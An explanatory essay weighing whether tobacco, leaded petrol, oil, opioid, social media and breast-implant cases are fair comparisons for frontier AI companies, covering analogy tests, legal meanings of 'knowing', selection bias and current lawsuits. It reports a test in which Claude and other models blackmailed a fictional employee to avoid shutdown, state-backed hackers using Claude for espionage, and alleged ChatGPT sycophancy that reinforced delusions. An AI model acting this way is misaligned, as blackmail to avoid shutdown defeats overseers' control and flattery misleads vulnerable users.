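# Which past industry harm cases are fair comparisons for frontier AI companies

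## Who compares AI companies with past industries

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) companies often compare them with industries that kept selling a harmful product after insiders knew of the harm. Cigarette makers are the usual example, but critics also cite oil companies, opioid makers, social media firms and sellers of leaded petrol. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made one of the best-known comparisons in November 2025. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI companies that keep quiet about the dangers of their products could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them.

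Amodei was arguing for openness and regulation. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that, in the same interview, he disliked a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, Amodei said, "No one." Amodei, who drew the comparison, runs one of the companies in question and has a commercial interest in looking like the exception, which is one reason people disagree about how much weight to give his candour.

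### What the companies make and what can go wrong

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model is a large computer program that developers train rather than write line by line. They adjust billions of numbers inside it until it predicts text, code or images well, and then train it further to follow instructions. The companies sell access to their models as chatbots (such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude), as a service that other businesses build into their products, and increasingly as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. At the time of the *60 Minutes* interview, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from some 300,000 businesses, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. They used Claude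 for customer service, medical research and programming, among other things. Cigarettes have one use and cause a short list of diseases, but AI models have many uses, so anyone who says a model is harmful has to specify which of three distinct harms they mean.

Present harm is injury to people who use AI now. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

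Misuse is damage that people do with AI. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed had China's backing had used Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies. Developers cannot simply remove the abilities that make misuse possible. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests new models, told CBS News that the capabilities that could help make a biological weapon are usually the same ones that help make vaccines.

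Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers gave Claude an email account at a fictional company. Claude read that it was about to be shut down and that the only employee who could prevent this was having an affair. It threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Almost all the popular models from other companies that Anthropic tested also resorted to blackmail. The experiment is evidence of a tendency rather than an injury, because the victim was fictional, the researchers had set up the test to leave few other options, and Claude stopped doing it after some changes.

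Others divide the risks slightly differently. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, keep misuse, call AI systems that pursue the wrong goals "misalignment", and add systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, which no single actor intends. Amodei has ordered the dangers by time, with bias and misinformation first, dangerous scientific knowledge next and a threat to human control last. The past industries all roughly fit under present harm, because they sold products that hurt people, though much of the damage from fossil fuels came decades after the sale.

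### The five industries

- From the 1920s, companies including General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold petrol containing a lead compound that stopped engines from knocking. Lead damages children's brains, and for decades scientists whom the industry paid did most of the research on whether the exhaust was safe.
- Cigarettes cause lung cancer, and researchers had published strong evidence of this by the 1950s. The manufacturers disputed it in public for decades, while their own scientists privately accepted much of it.
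- Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet. Scientists at the oil company Exxon forecast the warming from the late 1970s, and the company later paid for publicity that cast doubt on climate science.
- Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, in 1996 with the approval of the US drug regulator. It told doctors that the risk of addiction was lower than it was, and a wave of addiction and overdoses followed.
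- Social media companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earn money by holding people's attention. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, made public internal Meta research in which some teenagers said that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves.

### Politicians, bloggers and researchers

Politicians mostly use tobacco as the comparison. They speak of a "Big Tobacco moment", when courts and legislators finally turn on an industry. On 25 March 2026, after a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young user with addictive products, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, announced that "Big Tech's Big Tobacco moment has arrived". In the statement from his office (2026), he also said that court action was not enough and that Congress should pass his bill on children's online privacy. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk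 Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) added opioid makers to the comparison. J.B. Branch, who works on AI policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, welcomed the verdict and pointed to the tobacco parallel.

All of them were talking about social media. By June people were applying the phrase to AI. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, acknowledged that Markey had not meant AI, but argued that the same legal approach was starting to be used against chatbots. A week earlier Florida had become the first state to sue OpenAI. This version of the comparison therefore went from cigarettes to social media and then to ChatGPT. Lawyers may well be able to reuse the legal theory, but the evidence is harder to reuse, because a jury's finding about the design of Meta's and Google's apps shows very little about a chatbot.

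People who worry about losing control of AI also make these comparisons about one another. The blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine a friendly "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Shell work on capabilities, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club work on safety, and everybody goes to the same parties. The comparison mocks AI safety researchers, many of whom work for the companies whose products they fear. Alexander did not conclude that they should act like Greenpeace, because he thought a shaming campaign would mostly hurt the companies capable of shame and hand the lead to developers who care less. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) defends AI executives against the suspicion that they invented their warnings for profit.

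On AI safety forums, researchers have compared AI labs with tobacco companies as a question of personal morality. An Anthropic employee wrote that working at an AI lab takes less of a moral failure than working for a tobacco company, even though the lab may do much more damage. A critic replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year while a superintelligent AI could kill about 8 billion, and that AI staff feel better about themselves mainly because society has not yet stigmatised their industry. The critic added that they cannot claim ignorance, because most of them have heard the arguments and their own chief executives have acknowledged the risk. The employee answered that it is wrong to judge people by a forecast they do not share, and that failing to take such arguments seriously is a lapse most humans would make. Another commenter objected that most people do not have that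 much power over others, and that those who seek it take on a duty to use it well. The employee put the chance that their own work was a terrible mistake at around 25%, whereas a cigarette company's scientist in 1960 would have been more certain that smoking was dangerous.

Academic comparisons go back at least to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares large technology companies' funding of university AI research with the tobacco industry's funding of science. Grey and Segerie cover a wider range of cases, including cigarettes, OxyContin, Instagram and the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear-end collision. In each case, they find that companies began with decent intentions, gained clear knowledge of harm, and decided to carry on. They are more tentative about AI, writing that competitive pressure "might" lead developers to discover risks and release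 their systems anyway. The four precedents for this prediction are famous because they went badly, so they cannot show how often a company finds a hazard and withdraws the product.

### Four claims that need different evidence

In *Big Tech Knows It's Harming Kids* (2026), Senator Blumenthal of Connecticut, who helped lead the state attorneys general who sued the tobacco companies, accuses technology executives of a tobacco business model: "know it, deny it, & do nothing". Speakers who compare AI with past industries similarly combine four claims: the companies know about the harm, they hide it, they will delay regulation, and courts will make them pay. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

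To show that a company knew of a harm, an accuser needs evidence of what people inside it understood on a particular date, such as memos, test results or sworn testimony. In November 2026 nonprofit groups sued several AI developers, and according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the groups say the companies are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity. The leaders' public statements already show that they have the possibility in mind. Amodei, for example, said on television that Anthropic was "thinking about losing control of the model". But having a risk in mind is weaker than knowing of an injury. For present harm, an accuser can look for complaint files and internal studies, and will also need evidence that the product causes the harm, not merely that the two occur together. For loss of control, there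 are only experiments, early incidents and forecasts, so the argument becomes how likely a disaster has to look before a company can be said to "know" of it.

To prove concealment, an accuser has to show both what the company knew and what it told the public at the time. The eight states' unproven allegation that ChatGPT "lied to adults" is at least partly a claim of concealment. In September 2026, Amodei made a similar charge against his own industry, saying in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. He is in a position to know, but he also competes with the other companies, and a court would want documents to support his claim.

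Silence about risks is easier to measure than lying about them, but it proves less. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, found that 32% of the top 100 and an estimated 62% of the top 1,000 did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. It compares this to climate reporting before common disclosure rules. However, most of these companies use AI but do not build frontier models, and a company can leave a risk out of its reports because nobody there has thought about it. The study also found that the companies experts held most responsible for dealing with a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. That is concerning, but it doesn't show what anyone privately knew.

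The claim about delay concerns what companies do, including what they may do in the future. The tobacco and oil companies ran doubt campaigns, paid efforts to make settled evidence look unsettled so that governments would put off acting, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns of a "Deny and Delay Playbook" in AI. To prove a doubt campaign, an accuser has to find the payments and show that the evidence was settled when the doubts appeared. While the evidence is thin, a call for more research may be sincere. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) illustrates how hard the first requirement is to meet. It sets corporate influence campaigns such as Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter effort that served corporate interests, beside remarks by AI leaders, including Altman's line that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Its heading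 calls the remarks "consistent with" weakening the opposition, but they are also consistent with Altman saying what he thought. *The Grey Hoodie Project* has stronger evidence because it deals with money, but a grant shows only an opportunity for influence, and somebody still has to show that the funding changed the research.

Political spending also complicates this claim, because AI companies and investors fund opposing sides. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safety rules and opposes groups with funding from OpenAI's investors, as Rogelberg reported. The tobacco companies, by contrast, kept a common front for decades. Anyone who predicts that "the industry" will delay regulation therefore has to specify which companies they mean.

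Past wrongdoing tells us less about whether a company will have to pay than people tend to assume. A court can hold a company liable for a defective product without finding that it hid anything, and a company that hid a great deal may never pay. Payment depends on how judges treat the companies' defences, whether verdicts survive appeal, and what the companies agree to in settlements. On this question, the comparison with past industries has gained support. Courts have refused to let chatbot makers rely on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, and Stan reported that OpenAI faced more than 20 lawsuits by June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the claims the eight states brought in October echo those Meta had just settled. It also notes that the states share the same lawyers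 and that long passages of their complaints are identical, so the eight suits are closer to one argument than to eight. For scale, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the tobacco companies had to pay $200 billion to $240 billion in the first 25 years of their agreement with the states.

Lawsuits can also supply evidence for the other claims through discovery, when each side must hand over internal documents. Many cases end in a settlement without admission, in which the company accepts no fault and no court rules on what it knew. A large payment on those terms shows little more than that the company preferred paying to going to trial.

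The nonprofits' suit of November 2026 is the hardest test of the prediction because they are asking a court to act on a catastrophe that has not happened, on behalf of everyone it might affect. The states that sued the tobacco companies could point to sick smokers and hospital bills.

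## How to test a comparison

Whether the lack of sick people and hospital bills undermines a comparison between AI and tobacco depends on the conclusion being drawn. It matters if someone is predicting a settlement worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but not if they are arguing only that a company should not be the sole judge of its own product's safety. Arguments about these comparisons tend to get stuck because one side lists resemblances and the other lists differences, but nobody has said what the resemblances are meant to support.

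### Which resemblances count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the standard form of an argument from analogy. A familiar case resembles a new case in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the new case plausibly has that feature too.

The economist John Maynard Keynes and later the philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the features of the two cases into three groups. The positive analogy consists of the features both cases share, the negative analogy of the known differences, and the neutral analogy of the features nobody has yet managed to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the usual example, which pictures a gas as a crowd of tiny billiard balls. Billiard balls and gas molecules both have mass, but only the balls are coloured, and physicists have to find out whether the two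 scatter in the same way. As knowledge grows, neutral features move into one of the other groups. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked well for hydrogen, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the model's neutral analogies turned out negative for atoms with more than one electron.

Counting resemblances is a poor way to test a comparison, because resemblances are easy to find. John Stuart Mill came close to recommending it, since he held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein observed that "has the same colour as" behaves, logically, just like "is congruent with", yet nobody would infer from swans of the same colour gathering in flocks that congruent lines do too. AI companies and cigarette companies both employ lobbyists and pay their executives well, but so do companies that make vaccines,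 so these resemblances do little to show that the comparison is fair.

Hesse's remedy was to require a causal link, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the feature being predicted. That rules out the swan example, but it also rules out some good reasoning. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell, and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as well. His guess was right, though he knew of no causal connection between those properties and the attraction to points. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore proposed a looser test in 2010. There must be a clear connection of some kind, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the conclusion. There must also be no critical difference, meaning that the new case must not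 lack a feature on which the connection depended.

One prediction is that courts will make AI companies pay on the scale of tobacco. Cigarette makers had to pay because of, roughly, proof that smoking causes disease, a great many identifiable patients, states that had paid for their care, and internal documents that lawyers had fought to obtain. The industry's wealth and political connections were not among the reasons, so resemblance on those points doesn't support the prediction. Loss of control has no patients, which is a critical difference. A different conclusion is that outsiders should have a legal right to see the companies' safety research. The tobacco comparison is relevant here because the manufacturers understood things that their customers did not, and the absence of patients doesn't weaken it.

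Some analogies are meant to make a conclusion probable, while others are meant only to show that it deserves a serious look. Tobacco's history, for example, is a decent reason to investigate whether AI companies hide evidence, but a poor reason to believe that they do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that many of them did not need the two to be much alike. Some borrowed concepts such as deterrence, some drew lessons from schemes that had failed, and others cited the radical proposals of the 1940s as proof that governments had once taken such ideas seriously. Similarly, using leaded petrol as a warning against letting an industry control the research on its own product requires far less resemblance than using it to forecast what AI companies will do.

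### Lists, and how to cheat with them

The historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May turned much the same advice into a routine. They taught a Harvard course for officials, who knew little history but kept using it to justify decisions they already favoured. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they advised decision makers to first separate what is known, unclear and presumed, and then to list the similarities and differences between the present case and any precedent someone raises. According to Donato's *A Framework for Foresight* (2024), May's rule of thumb was that people who could not name at least three of each needed to keep talking. Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change one's mind.

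President Truman's war in Korea shows what the lists are for. Truman saw the North Korean invasion of 1950 as a repeat of the aggression of the 1930s. Even if he was right, The New York Review of Books pointed out in its review of the book, the comparison supported only driving the invader back and restoring the border, which the League of Nations had failed to do in the 1930s. Truman went well beyond that by sending troops into North Korea, and China entered the war.

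A writer who has already picked a side can still produce a biased comparison by listing likenesses and differences. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, sent him a memo comparing the American war in Vietnam with the French one. Bundy listed many differences and almost no likenesses. For instance, the French had half a million troops in a major war that was unpopular at home. But he had chosen France in 1954, when it was close to defeat. In 1950 France had not yet committed those troops, and its situation was much more like that of the United States in 1965.

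A critic can compare an AI company in 2026 to the cigarette makers of the 1990s, which had spent decades denying that smoking was harmful. A defender can use the same comparison to show how much better AI companies behave. A cigarette maker of the early 1950s is probably a fairer comparison, because strong evidence of harm had only just appeared then.

Using several precedents helps test a comparison. The political scientist Alexander George called it dangerous to draw lessons from a single case. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, a commentary on comparisons between Ukraine and the 1930s, cites Neustadt and May's view that a range of analogies is often more productive than a single overused one.

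### Eight questions and four ratings

A workable test puts the same eight questions to the past industry and to AI companies.

1. Which harm does the speaker mean: present harm, misuse or loss of control? A lesson from an industry that injured its own customers needs a separate argument before it reaches loss of control.

2. What evidence existed, and who held it? A good answer includes dates and names. If the evidence was in the medical journals all along, regulators and journalists share the blame. Private knowledge is more incriminating.

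3. How strong was it? Causal evidence beats a correlation, and a correlation beats a pile of complaints. Forecasts can be strong too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* remarks that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. That prediction is safe because the physics is settled, though, and there is no comparable science of how future AI systems will behave.

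4. What did the company tell the public, and what were its own people telling one another at the time? If the two agree, the company may still be behaving badly, but the charge has to be something other than concealment.

5. What did it do next? It may have warned customers, changed the product or withdrawn it. It may have paid for more research, which can be either diligence or delay, or attacked the researchers.

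6. Whom did the product hurt, and did they have a choice? The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, dealt with a small version of this in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer owed her reasonable care partly because she had no chance to inspect what she was drinking. In a later case a court refused to extend the principle to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could examine the crane and knew about the defects. A smoker who has read the warning on the packet is somewhere between the two, and addiction pushes him towards the woman with the ginger beer. People who never use AI are in a worse position than either of them if the danger is to society as a whole, since, as the California writers note, individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of those effects.

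7. What was the product good for, and what could replace it? A company that goes on selling a dangerous medicine may be doing the right thing if patients would die without it. The excuse is much weaker when a safer substitute is on the shelf.

8. Who picked this case, and from what list?

Each pair of answers then gets a rating. A match means both sides have the feature, with evidence of similar quality. A partial match means the feature holds only for some AI companies, only for one of the harms, or to a weaker degree. The cigarette makers' united opposition to regulation rates a partial match at best, because AI companies and their investors fund opposing sides. A mismatch means one side is known to lack the feature.

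Features marked "unknown" are what Hesse called the neutral analogy, meaning we don't yet know whether the two cases share them. Critics tend to guess that an unknown is a match, assuming the memos haven't come out yet, while companies tend to guess that it is a mismatch. An unknown is more useful with a note of what would settle it, such as discovery in a lawsuit or an outside audit.

The ratings do not add up to a score, because six matches on irrelevant points cannot make up for one mismatch on the point the conclusion depends on. A total would also hide the particular facts about a case that, according to the philosopher John Norton, every good analogy rests on. For this reason he doubts that any formal rule for analogies could work.

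### Four ways a company can "know"

Lawyers distinguish several states of mind that people ordinarily just call "knowing." Suppose a company sells a chatbot that sometimes tells users to take a dangerous dose of a drug.

The company is negligent if it never tested for this and a reasonably careful company would have, even if nobody there knew of the problem. It is reckless if a tester reported the bad doses, the manager in charge understood the report, and the company released the chatbot anyway without a good reason. The Model Penal Code, which many US states drew on when they rewrote their criminal laws, describes recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Under the same code, knowledge requires awareness that the harm is practically certain. The company would meet that standard if its own logs showed users getting such doses, and acting on them, week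 after week. Malice ordinarily means wanting to hurt people, which is rare in business, but US courts that award punitive damages often use a wider sense that includes conscious contempt for other people's safety.

Knowing harm, the usual charge against the past industries, covers legal knowledge and the more serious kinds of recklessness. For loss of control, recklessness fits better. Legal knowledge is nearly always the wrong charge because it requires near-certainty, and even most pessimists don't consider loss of control nearly certain. An executive who says on television that loss of control is possible has more or less conceded awareness of the risk. The remaining dispute is whether the risk is substantial and whether the company had a good enough reason to take it. Candour therefore gives an executive a defence against the charge of concealment but makes recklessness easier to prove.

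A comparison also depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. US courts disagree about whether to combine what different employees knew when none of them had the whole picture. If a junior researcher's warning never left her team, it is weak evidence of what the board knew.

### Verdicts, pleas, settlements and memos

A civil jury in the United States decides whether one plaintiff's claim is more likely true than not, based on the evidence each side chose to present. Jurors have to consider what the company knew before they find fraud, but they may not have to before they find a design defective. The questions on the verdict form are therefore better evidence of what the company knew than the size of the award.

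A guilty plea is better evidence of what a company knew, because the company itself admits the facts. But prosecutors and defence lawyers negotiate the wording, and the admission covers only particular conduct between particular dates. Some US offences, including the lesser form of misbranding a drug, need no proof of knowledge, so a reader has to look up which crime the company admitted.

A settlement without admission is the weakest evidence of what a company knew, and US courts do not let a plaintiff use one to prove that the underlying claim was true. The terms can matter more than the amount paid, because some settlements require the company to publish its files, which may show what it knew.

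A leaked memo is the most direct evidence of private knowledge, but it comes with the least context. It shows what one person wrote on one day, and the reader still needs to find out whether anyone senior read it, what the reply was, and whether the writer was right. The leaker also picked it, perhaps out of thousands of documents, because it looked bad. A company that encourages its staff to put their worries in writing will have a more alarming archive than one where people have learned to raise them by phone. Legal discovery helps because it brings out the documents written before and after the memo, including the routine ones.

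### The industries that are not on the list

Lists of past industry harms usually include cigarettes, leaded petrol and opioids because their makers' conduct came to light. The invented numbers below illustrate how much such lists can leave out.

Suppose that over a century critics accuse 1,000 companies of knowingly causing harm, and 100 of them are guilty. Twenty of the guilty companies lose so publicly that everyone remembers them, and somebody writes a book about those twenty. Every company in the book is guilty, although only one in ten of the accused was. If 600 of the 1,000 had been guilty and the same twenty had become famous, the book would be identical. Reading it therefore can't help anyone estimate what share of accused companies are guilty, or how likely it is that the next one is.

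The list causes a subtler problem when people use it to identify warning signs. In the earlier example of 100 guilty companies and 900 innocent ones, suppose that 90 of the guilty companies and 720 of the innocent ones paid for research on the safety of their own products. Only 90 of those 810 companies are guilty. Knowing that a company paid for such research therefore raises the estimated chance that it is guilty only from 10% to 11%, even though 90% of guilty companies did so.

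Now suppose the sign is shelving an unfavourable internal study, and that 60 of the guilty companies and 18 of the innocent ones did this. Of those 78 companies, 77% are guilty. A sign is informative when it is rare among innocent companies, and you cannot tell how rare it is from a list that contains only guilty ones.

The book's selection of cases is distorted in both directions. It also leaves out guilty companies whose secrets never came out, and companies that found a hazard early and withdrew the product, which leaves no lawsuit and little to write about. A better sample would start from accusations. For example, it could include every product that drew more than some number of US lawsuits in a given decade and follow each one to the end.

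Researchers who use history for AI policy run into the same difficulty. Several authors in the nuclear literature that Hatz reviewed concede that they have a single case, no way to rerun it, and a possibly biased record. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* chose moments at which regulation could have changed the outcome. Cases chosen this way can show how much harm secrecy does, but not how common it is. The report says it does not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of the tobacco and oil companies. Some commenters on the draft still objected to the choice of cases, and some argued that AI companies are more cooperative, since they publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. The objection is fair, but it has the same gap as the critics' warning signs, because publishing safety reports is good evidence that a company is not hiding harm only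 if companies that do hide harm seldom publish them.

### Silicone breast implants

Makers of silicone breast implants are seldom grouped with cigarette companies, although for several years their case looked similar. Dow Corning, the best-known implant maker, filed for bankruptcy on 15 May 1995 (*In re Dow Corning Corporation*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan). It was then facing more than 19,000 implant lawsuits, according to the European Rubber Journal's *Dow Corning emerges from Chapter 11* (2004). In November 1998 it filed a plan to pay $3.2 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Dow Corning Agrees to Pay $3.2 Billion in Breast Implant Case* reported that more than 170,000 women had filed claims alleging that the implants caused immune system illnesses, and that the only larger public health settlements were the tobacco industry's with four states. Anyone who took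 payment as proof of harm would have ranked Dow Corning just behind the cigarette makers.

Congress had meanwhile asked for an independent review, which the Institute of Medicine, the medical arm of the National Academy of Sciences, published as *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999). For connective tissue diseases such as lupus, its committee relied on full studies in peer-reviewed journals. The committee knew of numerous case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients, but the institute did not think it worthwhile to list them. The institute wrote that some of the women were very ill, but that it could find "no evidence that these women are ill because of their implants" (quoted in California Healthline's *BREAST IMPLANTS*).

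Case reports are weak evidence because when a great many women have implants, some will develop lupus anyway, and some were ill before they got them. *Breast Implant Illnesses*, a review by NCHR, an advocacy group that is sceptical of the reassuring studies, mentions that 6% of the women in the group's own research reported an autoimmune diagnosis from before they had implants. Even a large number of case reports therefore doesn't show which women the implants harmed and which would have been sick without them.

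The evidence did not support the immune disease claims, but manufacturers had already agreed to pay to settle them. When Dow Corning came out of bankruptcy in 2004, after nine years, it cited the academy's findings in its own defence. The company had an obvious interest in doing so, but it had not commissioned the review, so this is quite different from a manufacturer citing research it has paid for.

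That does not make the implants safe, and the comparison depends mostly on which harm the speaker means. The same committee accepted that implants are prone to rupture and hardening. Zuckerman and Lieberman (2005), in *What Does the Institute of Medicine Report Say...?*, complained that hardly anyone noticed this, although the committee had found such local complications to be frequent and sometimes debilitating. They also pointed out that the committee's reassuring conclusion rested on 17 existing studies of classic diseases such as lupus and scleroderma, with no new research. A study that counts lupus diagnoses will miss a woman whose symptoms never meet the criteria for one, so the conclusion is firmer for the named diseases than for the vaguer illnesses that some women describe.

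In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration reported a possible link between breast implants and anaplastic large-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of the immune system. In 2019 the manufacturer Allergan recalled its textured implants worldwide at the agency's request. This does not show that the women who sued in the 1990s were right, because they had not sued over this cancer, and it is associated more with the rough surface of some implants than with the silicone inside them.

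Dow Corning faced thousands of lawsuits over a disease link that the committee could not find, so the number of lawsuits against a chatbot maker is weak evidence that chatbots cause a particular injury. But a finding of "no evidence" can also become outdated. A careful researcher comparing implants with cigarettes as a cause of cancer would have written "unknown" in 1999 and "partial match" twenty years later.

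## What AI companies know about the harm their systems do

Lawsuits alone can't show that chatbots injure people. Better evidence about present harm comes from the company that most of the plaintiffs are suing.

### Users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people use ChatGPT while in a mental health crisis. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the suicide figure represents over a million people a week (TechBriefly, 2025) and the psychosis or mania figure about 560,000.

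These figures describe the users rather than ChatGPT's effect on them. As OpenAI itself pointed out, any product with 800 million users will have some who are suicidal. The count is also uncertain because suicidal planning is rare. If 1,000 of every million users are planning suicide, a detector that catches 900 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users will flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false alarms and warned that its estimates might change materially.

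The same publication has stronger evidence about how the chatbot behaved. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to write guidelines for handling these conversations, then scored its models on over 1,000 difficult test conversations of each kind. On psychosis and other severe symptoms, the previous version of its GPT-5 model followed the guidelines 27% of the time, and the updated one 92%. On suicide and self-harm, the scores were 77% and 91%. The company had picked the conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the 27% score doesn't mean the old model mishandled 73% of ordinary chats with psychotic users. The clinicians also disagreed with each other about roughly a quarter of the answers.

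OpenAI already had standard safety tests for suicide and self-harm, and wrote that it would add tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide in future releases. Its standard set therefore lacked those tests when it released the earlier models, by which time hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. This admitted gap in testing bears on negligence, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company knew of the failures and released the models anyway.

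These figures are not causal evidence. To establish causation, researchers would need to know what happened to the users afterwards and compare them with similar people who did not use a chatbot or who used a version with better safeguards.

### What the states allege

In a complaint filed on 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide. He wants the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable, and Stan put the potential penalties in the billions of dollars.

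The eight states that sued on 14 October are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not, and they make three groups of claims under it.

The first concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the person using it. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. They describe its imitation of human emotion as a way to make people dependent on it.

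The second concerns children. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states also object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, and accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

The third is that OpenAI rushed from one release to the next without enough testing. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite a broken pledge to spend a larger share of the company's computing power on safety research, as well as warnings from several whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs. This comes closest to a charge of knowing harm because it concerns what people inside the company understood. So far, though, the evidence is only what the states' lawyers have chosen to quote.

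Some of the language in the states' complaints goes well beyond the evidence. Idaho's lawyers wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in a complaint quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Iowa makes a narrower claim in a separate count over how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents, and for that count the states can quote the company's own admissions.

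OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry instead of for one company. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual chats, and all of the states' examples may date from before then. If so, they are weaker evidence that the product is dangerous now, but the timing doesn't change what the company knew earlier. The week before the states sued, the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some of the new protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers. The group campaigns on children's media and isn't neutral, but outsiders can repeat its tests, which they can't do with an allegation about an internal memo.

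By 18 October, nine state courts had similar claims before them. The legal group Tech Justice Law had just filed four more suits for individuals in San Francisco, on top of a dozen earlier ones, and the California courts were handling many of these together. A mother had filed a proposed class action in federal court over children's data, and British Columbia had sued in September. The state cases were only days old, so no court had yet tested their allegations.

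If the states win, the verdicts may be stronger evidence of concealment than of injury. State consumer protection laws are mostly about misleading claims, and in many states the attorney general does not have to prove that the product injured any particular person. Better evidence on whether ChatGPT causes suicides will probably come from the private suits, where the families have to argue causation, and from the documents that come out in discovery.

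### Hacking and biological weapons

The companies are the main source of evidence on misuse, because they can read the chats and almost nobody else can. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on accounts it banned for fraud, propaganda and hacking. Anthropic gave an unusually specific account of a spying campaign it disclosed in November 2025. It said that the hackers had targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases, and that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work but had sometimes invented login details that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces they needed to check its account.

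Even taken at face value, these reports don't show how often people misuse the models, because each company publishes only the cases it catches and chooses to disclose. But they do show that the companies know, and have said publicly, that people use their models to attack others.

AI companies have not reported any biological attacks involving their systems, but they worry that the systems could help people make biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used stricter safeguards because it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic science background make such a weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with an agent product two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

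The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its classifiers had not been running. The Next Web reported the scale in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, reports an eleven-month gap that the company had earlier missed, which appears to be the same lapse. Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but only to "low".

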